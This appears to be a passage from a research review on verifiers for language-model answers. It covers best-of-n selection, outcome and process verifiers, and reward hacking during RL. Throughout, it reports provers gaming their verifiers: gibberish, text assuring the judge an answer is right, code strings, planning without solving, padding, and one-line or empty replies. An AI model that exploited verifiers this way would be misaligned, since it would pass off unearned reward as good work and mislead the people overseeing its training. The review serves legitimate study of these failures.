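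Voting fails when the prover's most common answer is wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. With enough samples, 98% of the problems had at least one correct answer, but the accuracy of majority voting without a verifier stayed near 43%.

### Accepting answers and ranking them

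A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives a different curve. Suppose the system returns a random accepted answer and counts as having failed if there is none. Let s be the share of the prover's answers that the verifier accepts, and a the share that are both accepted and correct. Iyengar proves that for a given problem

success rate = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the n answers, and a/s is its precision on that problem. Drawing more samples never lowers the success rate, but it can't raise it above a/s. With a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the success rate can't exceed 79% on the easy problem or 8% on the hard one. The limit is much lower on the hard problem because nearly all the answers to it are wrong.

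Extra samples therefore lead to more false acceptances on the problems that need them most. If a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong when the prover is right half the time, and about half are wrong when it is right 1% of the time. For *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked accepted answers and found more false positives among problems that had needed more attempts. Language models doing the same check underestimated the errors. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) concludes that precision matters more than recall as the number of samples grows, because a verifier with many candidates can miss some right answers and still accept another.

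*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports how much random verifier errors reduce the success rate at a fixed n. A small language model answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each and was right 20.9% of the time. Selection with a perfect check reached 77.2%, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 32. When the researchers reversed 10% of the check's verdicts at random, selection reached 53.1%, and with 30% reversed it reached 28.7%. Checking only the answer's format gave 21.3%, about the same as no selection. Random errors of this kind lower the highest success rate that selection can reach, but they cannot make the rate fall as n grows.

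Picking the highest-scoring of n answers can make the success rate fall as n grows. Iyengar divides the scores into bins, multiplies the chance that the best score lands in each bin by the bin's precision (the share of its answers that are correct), and adds up the products to get the success rate. As n grows, the best score almost always lands in the top bin, so the success rate approaches that bin's precision. If a lower bin is more precise than the top one, the success rate can rise and then fall. In the blind-spot example, the success rate falls to zero because the top bin contains only wrong answers.

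On the hard problem, the system could do better by returning a random answer above a score threshold than by returning the top-ranked one. A threshold that accepted the top 1.1% of answers would let through all the correct ones and the blind-spot ones. At n = 1,000, returning a random accepted answer would then succeed 91% of the time, compared with 37% for returning the top-ranked one. This advantage depends on putting the threshold in the right place, and a verifier without the blind spot would do better by ranking.

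### Whether a fall is unavoidable

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the rise and fall "an inevitable property of a broad class of inference-time mechanisms", but their theorem is weaker. It replaces each proxy score with its rank u, the share of the prover's answers that score lower, and assumes that no two answers tie. A selection method has one setting for its strength, and each strength gives a probability density over ranks. For best-of-n, the strength is n and the density is n·uⁿ⁻¹.

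The theorem requires that greater strength multiply the density by a factor that increases with u, and that the derivative of the log density with respect to strength also increase with u. Best-of-n meets both conditions, because going from n = 10 to n = 20 multiplies the density by 2u¹⁰, and the derivative is 1/n + ln u. The gold reward must also be bounded, which a success rate always is. Under these conditions, Khalaf and colleagues conclude that the expected gold reward either moves in one direction as strength increases or changes direction exactly once.

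This allows the success rate to have four shapes: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and a steady fall. It rises and then falls when quality increases with rank among the lowest-ranked answers and decreases with rank among the highest-ranked. The later fall therefore requires the verifier to rank its top answers in the wrong order. If quality never decreases as rank rises, the theorem's assumptions still hold, but the success rate never declines.

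The claim of at most one turn also needs a further assumption. Take a verifier for which the top 0.01% of answers are right, the rest of the top 1% are wrong, the remainder of the top 10% are right, and everything lower is wrong. The success rate is

0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ + 1 − 0.9999ⁿ

It climbs to about 71% at n = 25, sinks to about 5% near n = 460, and then climbs towards 100%, so it turns twice. The proof uses a theorem about averages of a fixed function, but the function it averages changes with n. For best-of-n the gap is easy to repair. If r(u) is the average gold reward at rank u, integration by parts gives the slope of the curve as

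∫₀¹ r′(u) · (−ln u) · uⁿ du

The function being averaged here, r′(u)·(−ln u), no longer depends on n, so the curve changes direction at most as many times as r does. If quality rises with rank up to some point and then falls, the curve has a single peak.

The team's procedure for finding the peak, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks, and for best-of-n it solves

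∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

for n numerically, then rounds to a whole number. The left side is the slope of the expected gold reward, so the solution is the n at which the reward stops rising. On the hard problem it would return 239. A calibration sample of 1,000 answers would, however, miss the blind spot entirely 37% of the time, and the estimated curve would then have no peak.

HedgeTune can also set the temperature of soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random, with better odds for higher-scoring answers. To test this, Khalaf and colleagues had a 1.4-billion-parameter model write 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the gold reward equal to the proxy score except among the top-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the score rose. Even when this affected only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n got about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n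 from around n = 50. Because the researchers built in the fall, the result tests the tuning procedure but doesn't show how often such falls occur.

They also trained proxy preference models of 44 million parameters on up to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used a larger preference model as the gold standard. When the gold reward rose and then fell, soft selection at the right temperature reached the peak and avoided the later drop. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting ignored the proxy. These experiments did not test a verifier of correctness.

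### A learned verifier against an execution check

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) compared a learned verifier with a check that runs each candidate program. With one candidate (n = 1), both earned a gold reward of 0.079. As n grew, the gold reward of the execution check's choices kept rising, reaching 0.83 at n = 2,048. The gold reward of the learned verifier's choices peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.10 at n = 2,048, while the score the verifier gave them kept rising.

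The experiment is very small, with only 60 tasks. Each task hides a four-step program, and each step is one of six operations on whole numbers, such as adding one or squaring. The gold reward is the share of eight test inputs on which a candidate program gives the right output. There are only about 46,000 candidates, so 2,048 samples can cover up to 4% of them. The learned verifier is a linear formula, fitted separately for each task to 1,000 labeled programs. It uses only the program's length and the counts of its operations and of neighbouring pairs of operations, so it can't determine what a program does.

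The same researchers then repeated the test with about ten billion possible programs and wrote down their predictions in advance. They expected the linear verifier to collapse again, but it levelled off, going from 0.191 at n = 256 to 0.184 at n = 4,096, a difference that chance could explain. A stronger verifier, built from decision trees and 359 features of the program, was still improving at n = 4,096, where it reached 0.357. They found this rise in an analysis they added later, because their planned test would have shown a decline even for a steadily rising curve with some noise. The stronger verifier still kept falling further behind the execution check, and at n = 4,096 it earned 59% as much gold reward as the check did.

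The overall correlation between a verifier's score and the gold reward predicted these results poorly. If both were normally distributed, selection with a correlation of 0.5 would gain half as much reward as a perfect check at any n. The linear verifier's correlation was about 0.50, but it gained only 32% as much at n = 4,096. When Reddy M and Karmakar asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to score programs without running them, its scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, but its choices at n = 32 gained 74% as much as a perfect check. Best-of-n depends on the order of the top few candidates, which a correlation over all candidates measures poorly.

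### Curves that do not fall

In the same experiments with language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs and two models judged them. On 60 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, choosing programs with Haiku as judge earned 84% as much gold reward as choosing them by running the tests at n = 2, and 73% as much at n = 32. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, as judge, the figure went from 86% to 82%, a change within the noise. A falling percentage doesn't mean that the gold reward fell, since choosing by running the tests also improves with n. These judges had no special training as verifiers, and the experiments used at most a few dozen samples per problem.

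*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-n with trained outcome verifiers on MATH and the harder AIME. Accuracy rose with the number of samples and did not decline. But the comparison with the s1 reasoning model allowed at most 4,096 tokens for MATH, with 512-token answers, and 16,384 tokens for AIME, with 1,024-token answers. These limits allow eight samples for MATH and 16 for AIME. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats, compared with 5.0 at n = 400. If one answer in 1,000 falls in a verifier's blind spot, 16 samples would include such an answer only 1.6% of the time, so a verifier with exactly the flaw in the table above could have produced the same rise in accuracy.

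*Heimdall* (2025) describes a verifier that writes out its reasoning before judging an answer, which is now a common design. Majority voting levelled off at 70% accuracy, and using up to 64 verdicts per solution was significantly more accurate. The upper limit was the accuracy of a system that always picks a correct answer when one exists. Repeated verdicts average out errors that vary from one reading to the next, but they don't help when the verifier accepts a wrong answer every time.

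Reddy M and Karmakar searched 32 ordinary samples per problem for the program that the Haiku judge overrated most. On 13% of the problems where quality varied, they found a program that the judge scored at 0.8 or higher but that scored 0.2 or less on the tests. When they instead asked a model to write subtly wrong code, most of the code was correct, and the judge underrated it on average. The judge's worst errors were on the prover's ordinary samples, and finding them required the true scores. Best-of-n doesn't use those scores, so it returns one of these programs only when the judge also scores it above every correct candidate.

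## What happens when a model is trained against an outcome verifier?

RL rewards the prover for wrong answers that the verifier overrates. Each update makes the prover more likely to repeat those answers, which are then rewarded again. Best-of-n selection can also return an overrated wrong answer, but it doesn't change the prover. In some experiments, RL's feedback loop continued until such answers dominated the prover's output. In others, it stalled or never started.

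### How a mistake becomes a habit

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. In each round the prover writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the verifier scores them. The algorithm then measures how far each score r lies from the group's average:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

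If the verifier accepts one answer out of eight, that answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. If it accepts four, the advantages are +1 and −1. If it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't contribute to the prover's update. A lone accepted answer is therefore reinforced most strongly, and on a problem that is too hard for the prover, that answer may well be wrong.

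Training also reinforces a blind-spot answer more often as the answer becomes more common. An answer that makes up 1% of the prover's output appears in about 8% of groups of eight, and one that makes up 10% appears in 57%.

Correct answers benefit from the same loop, so the outcome depends on whether their probability grows faster than that of wrong answers the verifier accepts. In an invented example, a prover has only three possible answers to a problem: a correct one, a wrong one that the verifier accepts, and a wrong one that it rejects. Each answer has its own adjustable weight, and training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate.

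| Rejected answer | Correct answer | Blind-spot answer | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 42% | 16% | 42% | 58% |
| 23% | 17% | 60% | 77% |
| 7% | 13% | 80% | 93% |
| 2% | 8% | 90% | 98% |

At first both accepted answers become more common at the expense of the rejected one. Correctness peaks at 17%, when the reward is about 75%. After that, little of the rejected answer is left to displace, and the blind-spot answer grows at the expense of the correct one. The condition given earlier then holds: p·(dq/dt) > (1 − q)·(dp/dt), where p is the acceptance rate and q is the wrong share of accepted answers.

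In this example, log(h/g), where h is the blind-spot share and g is the correct share, grows at the rate (1 − p)(h − g), so the accepted answer that is more common at the start takes over. If the prover had started with 20% correct answers and 10% blind-spot answers, the reward would have followed the same curve, but the correct answer would have taken over.

A real prover does not have a separate weight for each answer. Moya and colleagues derive a more general rule for a verifier that never rejects a correct answer:

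d/dt log(q/(1 − q)) = p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·‖s_H − s_G‖²]

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the average directions in which a change of weights makes correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers, respectively, more likely. The last term, called hack bias, is never negative. It grows with q because wrongly accepted answers contribute to the update in proportion to their share, which makes it self-reinforcing. The first term, called leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones.

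In the three-answer example, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so q grows only if more than half of the accepted answers are wrong. Shared weights can make that threshold much lower. In the simulated run that started at q = 0.3, q still grew. The rule holds only for the prover's current weights. The three directions change during training, so growth at one moment doesn't guarantee growth later.

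### Random errors and systematic errors

The loop needs a mistake that the verifier makes repeatedly on the same kind of answer. If a verifier errs at random, no kind of wrong answer earns more than any other. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this case for GRPO-like algorithms and finds that the outcome depends on

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

A verifier that randomly accepts 60% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.3. Correct answers still get more reward on average, so training moves the prover towards them. If J is negative, training moves the prover towards wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* adds that the learning signal shrinks in proportion to J, because subtracting the group's average removes the reward that right and wrong answers both receive. Random errors should therefore mostly slow training down.

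In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of random and systematic verifier errors. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums of decimal numbers. With a perfect verifier, the share of correct answers rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. Moderate random errors in the verifier delayed the gains but had little effect on the final level. The same happened when the verifier rejected correct answers in one particular format, which the models learned to avoid.

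Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the right number, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and accuracy stalled below the level of clean training. When it accepted any response that contained a certain word, the result depended on the word. If the word was a polite opening, the prover put it in front of mostly correct solutions, and accuracy levelled off. If it was the name of a programming language, the prover began to write imitation code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

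The team repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers. The result depended mainly on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether responses containing it were correct more or less often than the others. Phrases associated with wrong answers caused collapse if they were common, but rare ones tended to disappear because the reward for correct answers worked against them.

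The verifier's initial error rate was a poor guide to how training would end. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but training against it ended worse. These errors were planted by hand in a simple arithmetic task, so they show what a blind spot can do, but not which blind spots learned verifiers have.

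### A more accurate verifier that was easier to exploit

The run that ended in opening braces was one of four in a comparison that also appeared under the title *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). All four runs trained the same prover on the same problems with GRPO. The first used only the rule-based program, and the other three added a small language model as a second judge. These were a prompted off-the-shelf reasoning model, a fine-tuned version of it, and general-verifier, which another team had trained to check answers in many subjects.

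A judge that is prompted but not trained for the task still counts as a learned verifier. Its verdicts come from a trained model, and a prover can exploit its errors in the same way.

The table shows each second judge's precision and recall on answers that the program rejected, and the prover's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Verifier during training | Precision / recall | Accuracy, graded by rules | Accuracy, graded by GPT-4o |
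|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 39.8% | 42.6% |
| Rules only | | 55.1% | 58.4% |
| Rules + prompted model | 0.68 / 0.49 | 58.3% | 60.4% |
| Rules + fine-tuned model | 0.73 / 0.62 | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| Rules + general-verifier | 0.90 / 0.86 | 57.8% | 60.0% |

Adding a learned verifier raised accuracy by about three points under rule-based grading and about two under GPT-4o grading. But the much more accurate general-verifier gave no better result than the prompted model. The table reports accuracy at each run's best checkpoint, so it does not show that the run with the fine-tuned verifier later collapsed and ended with a far worse model.

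Before that run, the complete checker, including its rules, looked reliable. On problems from the dataset used for training, 98.3% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 98.6% for the version with the prompted model, which the prover did not exploit.

Such figures measure how well the verifier judges ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their verifier on judgments of answers written by a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, then tested it on answers from the same model. That model made a serious attempt at every problem, so nonsense answers were rare or absent in the test, and accepting them would barely have changed the verifier's score.

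RL samples far more answers than the classification dataset contains, and it makes high-reward answers more common. The prover wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems per iteration, or about 3.7 million answers by iteration 450, when the reward jumped. The classification dataset contained 8,000. A kind of answer that occurs once in 100,000 would probably be missing from that dataset but would appear about 37 times in training, even if RL did not make it more common.

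The researchers then tested the verifiers on deliberately unusual answers. For 471 problems, they wrote wrong answers of 13 kinds, including meaningless text, empty filler, and text assuring the verifier that the answer was right. They report results for six kinds in detail, and fine-tuning made the verifier easier to fool with five of them. For example, its acceptance rate for one kind of assurance rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

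The exception was gibberish, where acceptance fell from 20.8% to 10.6%. Yet gibberish was one of the two patterns that the prover used against the fine-tuned verifier, and it never exploited the original verifier. Even a test of unusual answers can therefore mislead, because an average over a fixed sample of gibberish is weak evidence about the particular strings that a prover may find.

Two other verifiers, which give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of each reported kind of manipulated answer. The researchers think written reasoning gives misleading text more opportunity to influence the verdict. None of the four RL runs used either verifier, so it is unknown whether a model trained against one would learn to exploit it.

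### A weak and a strong verifier on the same rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied medical and scientific questions, where the exploited answers looked ordinary, unlike the bizarre ones in the mathematics study. Such questions often have no single right answer, so each came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts that a good response should mention. A language model marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share that it marked as met. This judge acts as an outcome verifier because it gives one score to the whole response, though it assesses more than correctness.

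The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on the medical and the scientific questions, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), both prompted models. For the gold reward they used a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which credited a criterion only if all three agreed. On Qwen's responses before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority vote on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of the criteria in each domain.

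To measure exploitation, they collected, every 25 iterations, the criteria that the training verifier credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject. If the verifier newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 39, the rate is 39%. The measure is conservative because it doesn't count criteria that only one or two panel members reject.

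Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The training reward rose steeply, while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. The rate also rose by about 25 points in medical runs with provers of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the first prover's small size doesn't explain the increase.

The loss also appeared on HealthBench, an external benchmark that grades medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians. The team scored checkpoints of both medical runs on 1,000 of its examples. Under the weak verifier, the score rose from about 0.23 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a quarter of its gain. Under the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

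The prover also earned undeserved credit from the strong verifier. The whole panel rejected 15% to 21% of new medical credits and 19% to 28% of new scientific ones, but these rates showed no upward trend. Some new credits would be wrong even without exploitation, because a verifier with inconsistent verdicts will sometimes credit an unmet criterion by accident. The steady rates show that the strong verifier kept crediting unmet criteria, but not that the prover was improving at getting them credited.

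Some of those credits may also have been deserved. On a separate set of about 3,200 expert judgments per field, the strong verifier matched the human labels about as well as the panel's members did. Its macro-F1, a score that weighs passes and fails equally, was about 80 out of 100, and theirs ranged from 79.4 to 81.3. The weak verifier scored 76.3 and 74.5 in the two fields. The team trained only once per configuration, so it did not measure chance differences between runs.

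Both verifiers made the same three kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, but the weak verifier made them about seven times as often. They credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them, credited claims that the response never stated, or accepted text on the right topic in place of the specific point. Before training, the weak verifier wrongly credited 10 to 20% of criteria on ordinary responses, so a model had many errors to exploit without searching for odd strings. Accuracy on ordinary answers therefore matters when errors are common, but the mathematics study shows that it stops being informative when they are rare.

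Using a stronger verifier could not fix flaws in the rubrics. When the panel's members compared medical responses using the rubric, they preferred the prover trained with the strong verifier to the original prover on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. They found the trained prover's responses more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. HealthBench has a similar but milder imbalance, so the trained prover's high score on it doesn't show whether the responses were better overall.

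### One judgment that decides the whole reward

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports the problem in training an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which agents handle email, calendars and other apps on a simulated phone. Its verifier uses a reference solution to check each action that changes something. A program checks details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and a prompted language model judges free text.

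When the researchers used an early version of the verifier as the reward for RL, the agent exploited the verifier's language model judge on search tasks. The agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its final message, and the judge accepted wrong answers. Search tasks require only one correct action, the message with the answer, so a single misjudgment could earn the full reward. Other tasks require several correct actions, many of which include details that a program checks.

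The team added a second check, the same for every task, on the style of the message. They report that it stopped this exploit and prevented further ones in follow-up experiments, but they give no figures for the reward or success rate during those runs. On 450 hand-labeled attempts, Gaia2's combined verifier agreed with the human labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone.

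## Are verifiers that score each step harder to exploit?

In Gaia2, the agent exploited its verifier on search tasks, where a single misjudgment could earn the whole reward. A process verifier seems to avoid that weakness because it checks every step of a solution. If it misses one wrong step in five, and the misses are independent, a solution with one wrong step has a 20% chance of passing, but a solution with three has only a 0.8% chance.

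Verifiers that score each step are often no harder to exploit. If a solution makes an early mistake and then does correct algebra on the wrong number, only one step may look wrong, so the verifier has one chance to catch the error. The number of checks also depends on how many steps the prover writes, so a one-sentence answer is checked only once. In RL, very short answers were the bigger problem.

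### Selection from a fixed prover

In the best-known early comparison, Lightman and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a process verifier and an outcome verifier from GPT-4 and used each to pick from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. The process verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems from MATH. The outcome verifier did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process verifier's lead over both grew with the number of solutions.

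However, the two verifiers had very different training data. The outcome verifier learned from 100 random solutions per problem. For the process verifier, the team mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current version of the verifier, so people were labelling its mistakes. In a smaller experiment, choosing examples this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. The team also trained small verifiers on identical solutions, and those that learned from step labels were the best at picking from 500 solutions at every training set size.

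The team deliberately left out RL, so it trained no prover against either verifier. All the solutions came from the same fixed prover that had produced the human-labelled ones. The results show that step labels make a verifier better at ranking ordinary answers from a prover whose solutions it was trained on.

Later comparisons in which verifiers select among solutions are less one-sided. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of verifier on the same data and had them choose among up to 128 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. At n = 128, the process verifier's picks were right 54.6% of the time and the outcome verifier's 49.2% with one base model, and 47.6% and 45.6% with another. Neither kind gained much from the extra samples. With the first base model, going from 8 to 128 solutions raised the process verifier's accuracy from 54.2% to 54.6%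 and lowered the outcome verifier's from 51.6% to 49.2%.

Accuracy under a process verifier can also fall as the number of candidates grows. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports this for verifiers of 1.5 billion parameters and a prover of 72 billion. Accuracy under the process verifier fell from 70.0% with 2 candidates to 57.7% with 24. Under the outcome verifier, it peaked at 67.7% with 4 candidates and ended at 63.3%. All these figures are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the test had about 90 problems and that the process verifier's drop was 11 problems.

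The comparison also favours the outcome verifier because it chose only once among N whole solutions, while the process verifier chose the best of N candidates at every step. Choosing the best of 24 moves the prover's distribution by at most 2.2 nats. These divergences add up across steps, so ten steps can move it by up to 22 nats, compared with 10 nats for best-of-60,000.

However, step-by-step selection does not always end in a fall in accuracy. With a verifier that Wang's team trained on both single steps and merged pairs of neighbouring steps, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 80.0% in the same test. When the team trained ordinary process verifiers on automatically labelled solutions, accuracy for a 72-billion-parameter prover rose from 23.3% with 2 candidates to 70.0% with 512.

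### How step scores become one reward

A process verifier scores each step of an answer, and developers have to choose a rule for combining those scores into one reward. An invented example shows how much the reward depends on that rule. Suppose the verifier gives each step a probability of being correct. It gives 0.95 to a step that only restates the problem and usually less to a step that advances the solution, since such a step can contain a mistake. The table shows the scores for four answers to the same problem.

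| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, correct solution | 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.90 | 3.35 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| The same, after six extra restatements | six more scores of 0.95 | 9.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Wrong solution with a confident last line | 0.95, 0.80, 0.20, 0.98 | 2.93 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| One restatement and nothing else | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

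None of the four rules gives the correct solution the highest reward. Adding a step with score r raises the sum by r, so padding increases the reward whenever r is positive. Adding the same step multiplies the product by r, which is at most 1, so an extra step never helps and deleting an uncertain one always does. Under the minimum, an extra step can't help either, and deleting the weakest step raises the reward. If only the last step counts, earlier steps affect the reward only by influencing how the verifier scores the last one.

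Merging steps can also raise the score. If the prover writes its four steps as one paragraph and the verifier gives that paragraph 0.70, the product of the step scores rises from 0.48 to 0.70. The minimum step score stays the same unless the verifier overlooks the weak part of the longer step.

The sum rewards length only because the scores here are positive. If a developer subtracts 1 from each score, every step that scored below 1 lowers the total, so the sum favors shorter answers. Taking logarithms has the same effect, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. The sum of the logarithms is also the logarithm of the product, so summing logarithms ranks answers the same way as multiplying the scores.

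### What happens when RL adds up the scores

RL also has to divide the credit among the steps. The usual method credits each step with the total reward from that step to the end of the answer. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong even when a verifier judges the steps sensibly. They trained a process verifier on the human labels from Lightman's team, and it gives positive scores to steps that look right and negative scores to steps that look wrong.

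In one nine-step answer, the three planning steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and the six solution steps scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. The planning steps get credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The first solution step gets −0.17 despite its score of 0.90, and the other solution steps also get negative credit. The update therefore makes the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely.

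When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, the run collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. The prover had learned to write about how it would solve a problem without solving it. Yet the verifier had done well in ordinary tests. It had the best average score at the time on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, and its choices among 1,024 solutions to MATH problems were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote.

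Zhang and colleagues saw a different result from adding up positive scores. They trained the same prover against two process verifiers, one trained to judge each step and the other to rank steps against each other. The reward climbed quickly, while accuracy fell and the answers grew long and repetitive. In one example, the prover botched the last multiplication in a problem about a sequence, then repeated "Sum of the first 9 terms" until the text broke down into fragments. The share of two-word and three-word sequences that repeated earlier ones came close to 1.

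Repetitive answers can also pass an answer-key check. In one experiment, Cheng's team doubled the process rewards and added an answer-key reward on a tenth of the problems. The run collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, highly repetitive answers that the answer check marked correct. The process verifier might have caught them, but its training data contained no such text. When the researchers gave these answers no answer-key reward, the prover learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition measure didn't detect.

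### The minimum as a remedy

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. To avoid rewriting the RL code, they transform the scores r₁ to rₙ:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / (exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T))

When the constant T is close to zero, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the sum of the transformed scores is close to that lowest score. Even with T = 1, every step in the nine-step example lost probability, and the first wrong step lost the most. The rule also keeps the reward within a fixed range, however many steps the prover writes.

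With this change, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks, against 48.3% for a run that used only an answer key. It matched the answer-key run's accuracy on MATH problems with about 30% of the training steps. However, these results come from each run's best checkpoint. At step 270 the process reward rose while the success rate dropped sharply, as happened in every run that relied on the process verifier alone. The prover now answered "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or returned an empty reply.

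This matches the prediction in the last row of the table. Cheng and colleagues add that their verifier reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether more steps will follow. Unfinished solutions and pointless ones can both look fine up to where they stop.

Another exploit came from the baseline used in the reward calculation. RL compares each answer with a baseline, the average reward of other answers to the same problem. In one version, the team subtracted a per-step average at every step. A five-step answer therefore had the baseline subtracted five times and a one-step answer only once, so the prover learned to pack everything into one very long step. The verifier then gave only one score, which defeated the purpose of scoring each step. Spreading the baseline over tokens, the word fragments that a model writes, removed this incentive.

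### Tying the steps to the outcome

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the scores themselves, using a method they call conditional reward modelling. For each step t, their verifier estimates hₜ, the probability that the solution first goes wrong at that step, given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that the whole solution is right is then

S = (1 − h₁) · (1 − h₂) · … · (1 − h_T)

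where T is here the number of steps. Training fits S to whether the final answer was correct and also teaches the verifier where the first error lies. In RL, step t earns log(1 − hₜ), so the step rewards add up to log S.

The prover trained against this verifier did not start repeating itself, and its accuracy improved along with its reward. It reached 77.8% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 71.6% for a prover trained against the ordinary process verifier and 76.2% for one trained with an answer key.

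That result is somewhat surprising, because rewards of this form are never positive, so a prover could avoid nearly all the penalty by stopping after one safe sentence. Something like this did happen when the researchers used the logarithms of the ordinary process verifiers' scores. The answers got shorter, and accuracy on the MATH problems was 71.4%, close to the 71.8% that Cheng and colleagues report for the same model before training.

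But answers also got shorter when the conditional verifier gave a reward of 1 − hₜ instead of its logarithm. Those rewards are positive, so adding steps should have increased the total. Evidently the baseline and the verifier's own errors matter as well as the rule for combining scores. Zhang and colleagues credit the link between steps and outcome. This is plausible, since a solution that stops early has no correct final answer, but the link would teach the verifier to penalize such solutions only if its training data included unfinished ones.

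### A different verifier, a later and different exploit

All of Cheng's runs that relied on the process verifier alone ended in exploitation, and Cheng's team concluded that this was inevitable. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) tested that conclusion with the same RL method, including the minimum rule, and two process verifiers built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. One verifier learned from human step labels. The other learned without labels, from the probabilities that the original language model assigned to "+" and "−" after each step when it read several solutions together. Gadetsky's team trained three provers, with three random seeds each.

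| Prover | Verifier trained on human labels | Verifier trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty replies from about iteration 30 | One correct opening step, then nothing, from about iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse within 50 iterations | No exploitation seen in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapse after several hundred iterations | No exploitation seen in 532 iterations |

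Qwen2.5-7B trained against the label-free verifier was asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. It stated that there were two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and stopped. The verifier scored this response 0.99. Unlike "Happy Birthday.", the response is correct and relevant, but it doesn't solve the problem.

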